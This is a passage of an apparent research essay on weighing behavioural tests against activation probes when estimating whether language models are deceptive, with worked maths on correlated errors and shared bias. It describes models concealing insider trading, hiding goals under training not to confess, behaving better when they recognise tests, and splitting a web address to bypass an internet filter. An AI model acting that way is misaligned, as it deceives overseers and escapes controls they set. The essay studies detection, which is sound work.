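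With yes-or-no results, a single conflict means little. In the earlier example, the test catches 80% of models with the disposition and the probe catches 90%. If their errors are independent, about 9% of all models will pass the test but set off the probe. If 30 models out of 100 did so, some of the assumed figures would almost certainly be wrong.

### A deceptive answer and a quiet probe

Sometimes a test records a deceptive-looking answer but the probe's score stays below its threshold. The probe may have missed a lie, or the answer may not have been a lie. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, distinguishes four mistakes researchers can make in explaining deceptive-looking answers, and tests for each with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

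*Deferred commitment* is the mistake of treating a model's later account of a choice as evidence that it had already made the choice. Shkolnikov told models to pick one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run then contained the same text and had the same internal state, so no run could hold a secret choice of its own. When asked later what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten options. When the instructions stated the secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability. So a model's explanation of why it misled someone is not, by itself, evidence of what it intended at the time.

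*Selection misattribution* is the mistake of assuming that a model preferred the answer it gave. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and a sampling rule picks one. Shkolnikov showed Gemma and Qwen an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it. The sampling rule allowed the false answer in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false, including some where the model had given the true answer a higher probability. In the other cases, repeated runs would never have produced a false answer. An evaluator with access to the probabilities can read them directly.

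A model may also prefer a false answer simply because the model is mistaken. *Utility misattribution* is the error of assuming, without evidence, that it prefers the answer because of what it gains by misleading someone. Shkolnikov cast the models as a stock trader who had used an inside tip, then measured their preference for denying it to their manager. Gemma's preference for denial was 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not already know about the tip than when the manager did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The effect depended heavily on the question's wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positive wording, but only 8 and 1 with negative wording.

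Finally, *emergence misattribution* is the mistake of crediting a model with inventing a strategy that its prompt or training supplied. Telling the models how to hide the tip, in addition to giving them a goal and a reason to hide it, raised concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

A tendency to conceal things is a disposition even if the strategy came from training or a prompt. But the strategy's origin affects the range of situations in which the model conceals things. If it does so mainly when a prompt describes the tactic, it may do so much less often when the prompt doesn't.

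### A quiet test and an active probe

The opposite conflict is more worrying, because a deceptive model that behaved well in tests would produce it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes such a case. An investigator led Mythos 5 through a simulated ritual of "releasing" its safety dispositions, then asked whether it would consent to retraining that would prevent it from releasing them again. The model calmly declined and said it would not sabotage anything or deceive its evaluators.

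Anthropic examined the model's activations with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates activations into short verbal descriptions. Some descriptions referred to weighing sabotage and to the company as an adversary. But the model's behaviour showed no serious resistance or sabotage, either in this session or in the wider audit.

At least four explanations could account for such a result, and each suggests a different follow-up:

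| Explanation | Follow-up | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a hidden disposition | Reduce its awareness of being tested, or give it more to gain from deception | Deceptive behaviour appears |
| The model represents the concept, but this doesn't drive its actions | Strengthen or weaken the representation | Behaviour changes no more than it does with unrelated changes to the activations |
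| The probe doesn't work in this setting | Score known honest responses from the same setting | The probe flags them too |
| The probe measures something else, such as the topic | Keep the topic and wording the same, and vary whether the model is being deceptive | The score stays the same |

Anthropic warns that the autoencoder can invent content. The conversation was also about the model's autonomy and its objections to retraining, so the descriptions may reflect the topic rather than the model's attitude to it. In another transcript, Mythos 5 responded sympathetically to an angry writer who swore at it, while the descriptions described the writer as manipulative and abusive. Neither word appeared in the conversation, so the autoencoder had not copied them, but it could still have been describing the scene rather than the model's view of the writer.

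A second internal method may not resolve the disagreement. Anthropic measured Mythos 5's evaluation awareness with the autoencoder, with probes, and by asking the model how likely it was that a transcript came from a test. All three measures distinguished tests from real use, but they correlated only weakly with each other. On tests built from real coding sessions, the probe scores were similar to those for real use, while the other two measures were clearly higher. An evaluator using only the probes might have concluded that those tests seemed real to the model.

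Changing the activations gives more direct evidence. In 200 test scenarios, Anthropic weakened a pattern of activation associated with behaving differently under observation. The model less often mentioned that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. Weakening two other patterns related to evaluation awareness had smaller and less consistent effects. As a control, Anthropic weakened unrelated patterns, such as one for the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. These changes affected misbehaviour too, by a similar or smaller amount. Without such controls, an evaluator could mistake a general side effect of the method for a hidden disposition.

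Suppose, for illustration, that the four explanations start out equally likely, and that reducing evaluation awareness causes a clear rise in deception 60% of the time if the model has a hidden disposition and 10% of the time otherwise. A clear rise would then increase the probability of a hidden disposition from 25% to 67%. Without one, the probability would fall to 13%, which is still too high to dismiss.

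A representation can affect some of a model's behaviour without affecting the behaviour that worries the evaluator. In a different version of Mythos 5, Anthropic weakened representations of being graded. The model then declared less often that it was following instructions, but Anthropic saw no severe increase in misaligned behaviour. Such an experiment has to measure the disposition in question, because a change in style doesn't show that the representation affects that disposition.

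Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 was sometimes internally aware that an action was off-limits, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the behavioural test missed the action. In one case, the model's instructions forbade direct internet access, and it split a web address into fragments to get past a filter. Its visible reasoning described the step as checking whether the network was reachable, while the autoencoder's output described a trick to bypass the filter. Anyone reading the commands could see what the model had done. The internal evidence makes an innocent mistake less likely, and so strengthens the case that the act reflects a disposition.

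### Which cue deserves more weight

If the follow-ups don't resolve the conflict, the evaluator has to decide which cue to rely on more. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* argues for internal evidence, at least on questions about how a model performs a task. Psychologists can learn a lot from human behaviour because they already know much about how people think and about distractions such as lapses of attention. Researchers know much less about the strategies a language model might use, or about side influences such as the format of a prompt, so the same behaviour fits many explanations. Studying the model's internal computations may distinguish between them.

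Suppose a deceptive model gives a false answer 60% of the time, while an honest one does so 5% of the time if the prompt's format suits it and 50% if the format confuses it. If the evaluator knows that the format suits the model, a false answer has a likelihood ratio of 12 in favour of deception. If the evaluator thinks the format is equally likely to suit or confuse the model, the expected rate of false answers from an honest model is 27.5%, and the ratio falls to about 2.2.

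But ignorance weakens the evidence from probes as well. In the invented example of a probe in a new setting, allowing for the chance that it no longer worked cut the likelihood ratio of a flag from 30 to 6.3. The argument favours a probe only if the evaluator knows more about what disturbs the probe than about what disturbs the test. It is stronger for experiments that trace or alter a model's computations than for a score that only correlates with labels.

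The argument is also about abilities and the computations behind them, whereas a disposition is a tendency to act. Two models that deceive equally often in every situation have the same θ, even if their computations differ. A behavioural test samples the behaviour that θ measures, but we need further evidence to link a probe reading to behaviour.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give a related reason to start with behaviour. They doubt that current probes can distinguish believing a claim from merely accepting it for some purpose, as a lawyer might accept a client's innocence during a trial. Unlike belief, acceptance changes with the practical stakes, so researchers need to watch what a model does as the stakes and the context vary. They compare this to research on fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields. Researchers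 discovered a mechanism that filters signals in these fish only after observing how they caught prey.

Friedman and Duede offer no data of their own, but *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) somewhat supports the idea that behaviour alone can reveal a stable tendency. Its statistical model infers a single underlying belief and uses it to predict actions it wasn't fitted to. For highly capable language models, the statistical model explained 60–90% of the variance. Predictions for a new framing or subject area held up better for capable models than for weaker ones. These results don't show that the method would work on a model that was hiding something.

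The main weakness of the behavioural case, which Friedman and Duede acknowledge, is that a model may act differently when it detects observation. In the FIBS hidden-goal test, only internal evidence could distinguish the lying model organism from the honest one, but the researchers could measure the probe's error rates only because they already knew which was which. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) recommend supplementing behavioural experiments with studies of mechanisms, and warn against dismissing a model's competence because its methods differ from a person's. The same caution applies to deception, which can harm a user even if the process behind it is nothing like human lying.

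Neither kind of evidence therefore deserves more weight in every case. Behaviour should usually get most of the weight when an evaluator is estimating how often a model flatters users in ordinary conversations, where it has little reason to suspect a test. If the model could be concealing a hidden goal, passing a behavioural test may have a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning that the model would be about as likely to pass with the goal as without it. Even a mediocre probe could then supply most of the evidence.

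## What correlated errors do to the combined estimate

The weighted average and the multiplication of likelihood ratios both treat the errors of a test and a probe as independent. If the two tend to err in the same direction, the probe corrects fewer of the test's mistakes, so the combined estimate is less accurate than the formulas imply, and the best weights change. An evaluator needs the error correlation, ρ, to calculate the size of these effects. Measuring ρ is a separate problem, so the values in these examples are invented.

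### The weights for two cues

Maloney, in *Sensory Cue Integration*, a set of lecture slides, marks the step where independence enters the derivation: the variances of the two weighted errors simply add. In general, the variance of a sum also includes twice the covariance. The covariance of the two errors is ρσ₁σ₂, so for a weight w on the test

variance = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

This is still a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point is at

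w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

where the variance is

σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

When ρ = 0, both expressions reduce to the earlier ones. *Weighted linear cue combination with possibly correlated error* (Oruç, Maloney and Landy, 2003) treats correlated errors in perception, and Landy and colleagues cite it for cues with correlated Gaussian errors.

In the earlier example, the test gave 20% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the probe gave 35% with a standard deviation of 15. The last column of the table shows how accurate the estimate really is if the evaluator ignores the correlation and keeps the weights of 0.69 and 0.31.

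| Error correlation | Weight on test | Weight on probe | Estimate | Standard deviation | Standard deviation with the old weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 24.6 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 23.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 22.1 | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | −0.24 | 16.5 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.64 | −0.64 | 10.5 | 8.8 | 11.3 |

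At a correlation of 0.5, the evaluator who keeps the old weights reports a standard deviation of 8.3, but the actual figure is 10.1, slightly worse than the test alone. With the correct weights, the reported standard deviation matches the actual one, but adding the probe lowers it only from 10 to 9.8. An independent probe with a standard deviation of 52 points would achieve the same reduction.

Maloney's slides conclude that when cues are independent, it is always better to use all of them, provided one uses them wisely. But when the errors of the probe and the behavioural test have a correlation of 0.67, the best combined estimate gives this probe no weight.

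Correlation also affects the check for conflict between the cues. The variance of the gap between them is σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂, so the gap should usually be smaller when their errors are positively correlated. The 15-point gap in the example is 0.8 standard deviations if the errors are independent, 1.1 if they correlate at 0.5, and 1.6 if they correlate at 0.8. An evaluator who assumes independence when the errors are positively correlated will therefore require too large a gap before concluding that the cues disagree.

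### Why a weight can be negative

It seems absurd that a test score of 20 and a probe-based estimate of 35 could together imply 16.5. To see why they might, split the probe's error into a part that follows the test's error and a part unrelated to it:

probe's error = (ρσ₂/σ₁) × test's error + unrelated noise

The multiplier ρσ₂/σ₁ is 1.5ρ here. At a correlation of 0.67 it equals 1, so the probe's estimate is the test's estimate with extra noise and adds no information to the test score. At lower correlations, the probe reproduces only part of the test's error, so comparing the two estimates helps to correct that error.

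At 0.8 the multiplier is 1.2, so the probe exaggerates the test's error. When the test is 10 points too high, the probe is on average 12 points too high. If the probe reads higher than the test, the likeliest explanation is then that both are too high and the probe more so. The expected error in the test, given the gap between them, is

(ρσ₁σ₂ − σ₁²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) × (x₂ − x₁) = 20/85 × 15 = 3.5

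Subtracting 3.5 from 20 gives 16.5.

Two of the visual depth cues that Landy and colleagues describe behave much like this. The relative motion of two points and the difference between the two eyes' views both indicate how far apart in depth the points are, but only if the observer knows the viewing distance. The depth estimated from motion is proportional to that distance, while the depth estimated from the two eyes' views is roughly proportional to its square. If the true depth is 10 cm and the observer overestimates the viewing distance by 10%, motion gives 11 cm and the two eyes' views give 12.1 cm. Dividing the second estimate by the first reveals the 10% error, and correcting for it gives 10 cm, which is lower than both estimates.

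Landy and colleagues include the shared unknown, viewing distance, in the calculation. For every combination of depth and distance, they calculate the likelihood of each cue's data and multiply the two likelihoods. They then average over the distances. Multiplying the likelihoods for depth alone would give the wrong answer, because the cues are independent only when both depth and distance are fixed.

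The depth example works because geometry determines how each cue depends on viewing distance. No such law links a test's errors to a probe's, so an evaluator would have to rely on estimates of the correlation ρ and both standard deviations. Suppose the evaluator uses the weights for a correlation of 0.8. If that is the true correlation, the combined estimate's standard deviation is only 0.2 points lower than the test's alone. If the true correlation is 0.5, the standard deviation of the combined estimate is 11.0, and if the errors are independent, it is 12.8.

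Even the sign of the probe's weight is uncertain. If the probe's standard deviation is 12 instead of 15, its weight at a correlation of 0.8 changes from −0.24 to +0.08, and a study with ten model organisms could easily be too small to distinguish 12 from 15. A negative weight would also be hard to defend, because a more alarming probe result would lower the estimated rate of deception. Unless there is a well-understood reason for the probe to exaggerate the test's errors, I expect most evaluators would do better to replace a negative weight with zero.

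### How many cues there really are

Evaluators often have more than two cues, such as probes at several layers or several judges reading the same transcripts. Suppose there are n of them, each with error variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. By symmetry, they should all get the same weight. The sum of their errors has n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, and averaging divides the total by n²:

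variance of the average = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

An average of m independent cues would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of cues:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Correlation inflated the variance of repeated runs on one prompt by the same factor, 1 + (n − 1)ρ. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ but stays below it.

| Error correlation | 2 cues | 5 cues | 10 cues | 100 cues | Ceiling |
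|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem for sources in general, but mostly for errors that follow a joint Gaussian distribution. They found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on precision tend to be "remarkably low". The value of each extra source can also fall rapidly. At a correlation of 0.5, the second source adds the equivalent of 1/3 of an independent source, the third adds 1/6, and the fourth adds 1/10.

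The ceiling exists because each error has a shared part, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging shrinks the second part but leaves the first:

variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

If cues each have a standard deviation of 10 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the combined estimate cannot fall below 7.1 however many cues are combined, and two independent cues would be enough to reach that value.

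This affects how an evaluator should spend a budget. Ten such probes have a combined standard deviation of 7.4, and adding ninety more like them lowers it only to 7.1. Adding one independent cue instead lowers it to 6.0 if the cue has the same standard deviation as each probe, 10, and to 6.6 if the cue's is 15. An independent cue can therefore reduce the combined error more than any number of additional probes with correlated errors, even if it is less accurate than each of them.

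Some of the loss is avoidable when the correlation comes from shared data. *Combining Overlapping Information* examines this situation for experts who have seen some of the same evidence. Suppose two evaluators each report an average from 20 equally informative transcripts, and 10 of those transcripts are the same. The errors of the two averages correlate at 0.5, so combining them gives the precision of 1.33 × 20, or about 27, different transcripts. The evaluators have 30 different transcripts between them, but averaging their reports counts the shared ones twice. Pooling the transcripts and counting each once gives the precision of all 30.

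### Correcting the likelihood ratio

The same factor corrects the sum of the logarithms when the question is whether a model has a disposition at all, under fairly strict conditions. The scores must be Gaussian, their variances and correlations must be the same in models that have the disposition as in models that don't, and every cue must separate the two groups equally well. Any given difference between the cues' scores is then equally likely in both groups, so only the average score is informative.

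Suppose the disposition raises each score by δ on average, and let M be the midpoint between the two groups. One cue with score x has a log likelihood ratio of δ(x − M)/σ². For the average of n scores, the evaluator replaces σ² with the variance of the average, which gives

log likelihood ratio of the average = nδ(average score − M) / (σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ])

The numerator, divided by σ², is the sum of the separate log likelihood ratios. The evaluator can therefore add these ratios as if the cues were independent and divide the total by 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

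If five independent probes each give a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of deception, the combined ratio is 3⁵, or 243, which raises a 10% prior probability of deception to 96%. If the probes' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the evaluator divides the logarithm of 243 by 3. The combined ratio is then 6.2, and the probability rises only to 41%. Even a hundred such probes would give a combined ratio below 9.

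The shortcut fails when some cues are more informative than others. In the earlier example, θ was 10 for every honest model and 40 for every deceptive one. The test score of 20 and the probe's 35 nearly cancelled, for a combined log likelihood ratio of −0.17. At a correlation of 0.5, dividing by 1.5 gives −0.11, which still looks neutral. The correct calculation uses the new weighted average of 22.1 and its variance of 96.4:

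30 × (22.1 − 25) / 96.4 = −0.89

The combined likelihood ratio is 0.41, which is moderate evidence of honesty. The correlation reduced the influence of the probe, which was the only cue that favoured deception. So allowing for correlation doesn't always make the combined evidence weaker.

At a correlation of 0.8, the same two scores would give a likelihood ratio of 0.07, which is much stronger evidence of honesty than the 0.22 from the test alone. All of the extra strength comes from the negative weight on the probe.

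### When the test and the probe miss the same models

When the test and the probe each report only "clean" or "flagged", a different calculation is needed, because their misses and their false alarms can be correlated to different degrees. In the earlier example, the test missed 20% of models with the disposition and the probe missed 10%. Each flagged 10% of models without it, and the evaluator started from a 5% probability that a model had the disposition.

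If the two tools miss models independently, they both miss 2%. To allow for correlation, score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. With miss rates m₁ and m₂,

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

At a correlation of 0.4, the probability that both tools miss the disposition is 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.12, or 6.8%. Of 10,000 models, 500 have the disposition, and both tools miss 34 of those instead of 10. If false alarms are still independent, 7,695 models without the disposition also get two clean results. The probability that a model has the disposition after two clean results is therefore 34/7,729, or 0.44%, compared with 0.13% under independence.

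A clean probe result alone would have lowered the probability to 0.58%. The clean test result adds little because the test also misses 34 of the 50 models that have the disposition but go undetected by the probe.

If the correlation is high enough, passing the behavioural test after a clean probe result becomes evidence that the model has the disposition. Models without the disposition pass the test 90% of the time, so a pass is evidence that a model lacks it only if fewer than 90% of the models with it that the probe missed would also pass. That share reaches 90% when 9% of models with the disposition get past both tools, which happens at a correlation of (0.09 − 0.02)/0.12, or 0.58.

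The effect above this point is small. With these miss rates, the correlation cannot exceed 0.67, where the test misses every model that the probe misses and the probability after two clean results is 0.65%. But at that maximum, a flag from the test combined with a clean probe result would prove that the model lacks the disposition, because the test would never flag a model whose disposition the probe had missed. Nobody should rely on that inference without very good evidence about the correlation. As with a negative weight, it is sensible to give the test no weight once the probe has come out clean.

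Correlated false alarms do their damage elsewhere. The table gives the probability of the disposition after each pair of results, again starting from 5%.

| Test | Probe | All errors independent | Misses correlate at 0.4 | False alarms correlate at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 0.13% | 0.44% | 0.12% |
| flag | clean | 4.5% | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| clean | flag | 9.5% | 7.2% | 14.9% |
| flag | flag | 79% | 80% | 45% |

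An evaluator who wants to show that a model is not deceptive should worry most about whether the test and the probe miss the same deceptive models, while one who wants to show that a model is deceptive should worry about whether they wrongly flag the same honest ones. A single correlation estimated over all models would not separate these two kinds of shared error.

### Two lines of evidence for safe software

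Safety engineers have a similar problem when they support a claim about software with two kinds of evidence, as they sometimes do, hoping that each will make up for the other's weaknesses. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculate how much this helps in a simplified case. The claim is that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The evidence is a long series of tests without a failure and a formal verification that the software meets its specification.

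The tests are evidence only if the *oracle*, the procedure that decides whether each output was correct, is right, and the verification is evidence only if the specification is right. Littlewood and Wright assume the worst case, in which a wrong oracle never reports a failure and any software passes verification against a wrong specification. They expect the two mistakes to be correlated, because doubt about the specification probably also casts doubt on the oracle.

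The paper's first example has 4,602 tests without a failure and a 20% chance that the specification is wrong. It assumes that verification is infallible if the specification is right. If the oracle is right whenever the specification is wrong, the remaining doubt about the claim is 0.022%. If the oracle is instead wrong whenever the specification is wrong, the doubt is 9.8%, over 400 times as much.

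In a less extreme example, the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being right, and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.375. The doubt is 12% with verification alone, 7.4% with testing alone, and 6.2% with both. If the mistakes were independent, Littlewood and Wright's formula would give 6.6% with testing alone and 3.2% with both. So adding verification to testing halves the doubt when the mistakes are independent, but removes only about a sixth of it when they are moderately correlated.

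In Littlewood and Wright's most encouraging example, testing and verification each leave a doubt of 12%, and together they reduce it to 4.5%. Littlewood and Wright give the covariance between the assumptions as 0.075, but the probabilities they list imply −0.075. The oracle is wrong in 29% of cases where the specification is wrong and in 62% of cases where it is right, so each assumption is more likely to hold when the other fails. With a covariance of +0.075 and everything else unchanged, the formula gives a combined doubt of 9.1%, which is a much smaller improvement on 12%.

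Littlewood and Wright also found that favourable evidence can reduce confidence. In one example, confidence in the claim starts at 80.0%. A successful verification alone raises it to 96.6%, and failure-free testing alone raises it to 99.96%. Both together raise it to only 96.7%, so adding the verification to the tests lowers confidence.

The explanation is the same as for the clean test that counts against a model. In this example, software has less than a 1% chance of passing verification against a correct specification, but it always passes against a wrong one. A pass therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. Since a wrong specification usually comes with a wrong oracle, the pass also makes the test results less trustworthy. Littlewood and Wright suspect that some of these numbers are unrealistic, and they take no position on whether the effect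 arises when real experts judge real systems.

For an evaluator of language models, the written definition of deception serves as the specification. If the definition doesn't cover misleading omissions, checking the judge and the probe separately against it would not reveal that both miss them.

### Shared bias

The correlation ρ describes errors that vary from one model to another. On some models the test and the probe both read too high, and on others they both read too low. With enough models whose true dispositions are known, an evaluator could estimate the size of these shared errors and allow for them in the weights and the standard deviation.

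A shared bias is the same on every model, so it does not affect ρ. Calculating a correlation subtracts each cue's average error, which removes the bias. Two cues could both be biased 5 points low on every model and still have an error correlation of zero.

If two cues share the same bias, no weights that sum to one can remove it. When both cues are 5 points too low, the combined estimate is also 5 points too low, even if one weight is negative. Adding cues with the same bias makes the error more misleading, because the standard deviation shrinks while the bias stays the same. Averaging ten cues with independent random errors, each with a standard deviation of 10, gives a combined standard deviation of 3.2, so the truth is 1.6 standard deviations from the expected estimate. With a hundred cues, the combined standard deviation is 1, and the truth is 5 standard deviations away.

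An evaluator can subtract a shared bias of known size, and can treat a suspected bias of unknown size as another uncertain error. If the bias is equally likely to be in either direction and has a standard deviation of τ, it adds τ² to the variance of every cue and to the covariance of every pair. For independent cues with a standard deviation of 10 points and a τ of 5, each variance rises from 100 to 125 and each covariance from 0 to 25. The correlation between cues is then 0.2, so the effective number of cues cannot exceed five. The standard deviation of the combined estimate stays above τ, or 5 points, however many cues the evaluator adds.

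## Why one training history correlates the errors

To allow for correlated errors and shared biases, an evaluator needs some idea of their size and source. In a language model, the main source is probably training, which shapes both the answers counted in a test and the activations used by a probe. Training can also shape the labels that both methods depend on.

Both scores depend on the disposition, which is why either is worth having. But training also gives a model other properties, such as an ability to recognise tests. If one of these affects both scores, they will rise and fall together even among models with the same disposition. Suppose such a property accounts for a share s₁ of the variance of the test's error and a share s₂ of the variance of the probe's error, and nothing else links the two errors. Then

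size of the error correlation = √(s₁s₂)

If the property accounts for half of the error variance in both the test and the probe, the correlation between their errors is 0.5. If it accounts for half of the test's error variance and none of the probe's, it makes the test noisier but the correlation is zero. If it raises one score and lowers the other, the correlation is negative, and averaging the scores cancels part of the error. A property that every model has to the same degree causes a shared bias but no correlation.

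### Training that changes how a trait shows

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to act as an assistant. Post-training can change a model's answers without much changing its internal representations. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions a set of German texts and asked whether a person or an AI had written each one. Linear probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked human texts as more likely to be AI-written than the AI texts. On average, the post-trained versions gave worse answers than the base models.

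Two of the models had published checkpoints from each stage of training, so Laubrock could swap internal states between stages and see which ones carried the change. From the middle layers onward, the states after the text carried it, where the model processes the question and forms its answer. The states at the text contributed only in earlier layers, and only in one of the two models. A probe that reads the text positions should therefore largely avoid this source of error, but a probe that reads the answer position may be affected by it, as the answers are.

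Training can also disturb the probe alone. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a model fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. A linear conversion between the old and new activations, fitted without labels, restored their performance in all nine cases. The activations still contained the information, but in a different form. An evaluator who reused an old probe on a new checkpoint would get large errors mostly unrelated to those of the behavioural test.

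The errors correlate when the same piece of training disturbs both cues. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) comes close to showing this. The researchers gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Some copies learned the behaviour from documents describing it and others from chats demonstrating it. The researchers then trained all the copies not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An AI investigator used a range of tools to try to identify each behaviour. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest combination (documents and the weaker method) and 22.2% on the hardest (chats and the stronger method).

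On the easiest models, adding tools that read or altered activations raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On the hardest models, the tools lowered it by 3.8 percentage points. The training that made these models hardest to question therefore also made the internal tools unhelpful. Because the investigator could always chat with the model too, the experiment doesn't measure how useful the internal evidence was by itself.

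Suppose a test and a probe each detect a behaviour in 51.3% of the easy models and 22.2% of the hard ones, and their misses are independent within each group. Across an equal mix of the two groups, their misses would correlate at only 0.09. With detection rates of 80% and 20%, the correlation would be 0.36. The training method therefore has to change detection rates by a very large amount before the correlation becomes a serious problem, and an evaluator who knows the method can avoid the problem by using the error rates for that group.

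### Labels that repeat the model's answers

A probe can also reproduce the errors in a model's outputs because of how researchers label the probe's training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows this with a game in which a model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should tell allies the true value and rivals the opposite. With allies, the true value is also the answer the model should give, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be learning either one.

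A version of Google's Gemma-2-9B learned this game from rewards and then lied in every rival conversation tested. The ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on those conversations, so it ranked nearly every pair of them in the wrong order. An evaluator who compared the probe's output with the model's answers would have found almost perfect agreement, even though both were wrong. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, though they also had about twice as many training examples.

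Checking the probe on more ally conversations would not have exposed the problem. In a related experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were perfect on new ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Such labels do not always cause an inversion. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, probes trained on ally conversations had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

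Correct labels can also cause shared errors. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model became better at recognising AI-written newspaper and textbook passages, but its answers reversed on chat messages. On those messages, the model's answers followed a probe of the base model that had also learned from news texts. The probe and the fine-tuned model had each picked up a pattern that works for news but fails for chat, so each would have seemed to confirm the other.

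The judge that scores the behavioural test may also supply the probe's labels, as it mostly did for the real transcripts in AgentDecept. Suppose a model deceives in 10% of runs and the judge misses 30% of those deceptions. The test then gives a rate of 7%. A probe that reproduces the judge's labels perfectly also gives 7%, so it adds no information.

### Recognising the test

Evaluation awareness can change a model's output and its activations together. Take the earlier example of a model that deceives in 1.5% of test runs but 7% of the same situations in real use. Even if a probe for deceptive answers classifies every test response correctly, it will detect deception in only 1.5% of them, so the behavioural test and the probe will both underestimate deception in real use by 5.5 percentage points. A probe for a hidden goal might still detect that goal if the model represents it while behaving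 well.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats internal activations and external actions as separate surfaces for oversight. It also warns that the pressures that degrade oversight could compound. It says one of these pressures is already visible, as models get better at recognising tests and adjusting their behaviour. Training seems to strengthen this ability. Laubrock cites work by Heidari and colleagues, who tracked one model through its published checkpoints and found that the base model already represented whether it was being evaluated, and that supervised fine-tuning amplified this representation.

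Evaluation awareness could also push the two cues in opposite directions. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) applied a probe for test-like prompts to several datasets from deception research. The probe classed 37% of the prompts in one dataset as test-like, 81% and 94% in two others, and every prompt in a set about insider trading. It also tended to score deceptive transcripts as more test-like than honest ones, though the researchers consider this finding tentative.

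A deception probe trained on such data may partly learn to recognise tests. If so, a model that treats a prompt as a test would behave better but get a higher deception score, so the errors would be negatively correlated. How likely this is depends on what the awareness probes detect. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), which studies one small Llama model, warns that these probes may respond to the layout of benchmark prompts. To establish even the sign of the correlation, an evaluator needs an experiment that changes the model's awareness and records both scores.

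### Choosing the version that passes

A developer may train several versions of a model and release the one that does best on its tests. Suppose ten versions all deceive in 10% of cases, and the test's errors have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The lowest of the ten measured rates will average 5.4%, so the released version's result probably includes an unusually large error in its favour.

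An independent probe would still average 10% on that version. If the probe's errors have a standard deviation of 4 points and a correlation of 0.5 with the test's errors, it will average 6.9%. The evaluator then sees two low readings and no evidence of the nine versions the developer rejected. Rerunning the same prompts would remove the test error caused by chance variation in the answers, but not the error caused by the choice of prompts.

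No study seems to have directly tested how such selection affects a probe. The nearest evidence concerns training that improves scores on standard tests more than it improves the model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of harmless chats and code with security flaws. Training on the flawed code alone makes such models give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. With up to 90% flawed code in the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when the model was told to format its answers as Python strings, 22.3% were misaligned for the mixture with 20% flawed code and 25.0% for the one with 90%.

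A developer who compared these mixtures on the standard questions would see almost no difference between them. Running a probe on the same answers might not help, because nearly all of them were harmless. Later training on good examples had a similar effect. After training on 10,000 harmless chats, a model previously trained only on flawed code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the formatting instruction, the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%. That is still low, so the extra training did reduce the problem, but the standard questions made the improvement look larger than it was.

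### A predecessor from the same pipeline

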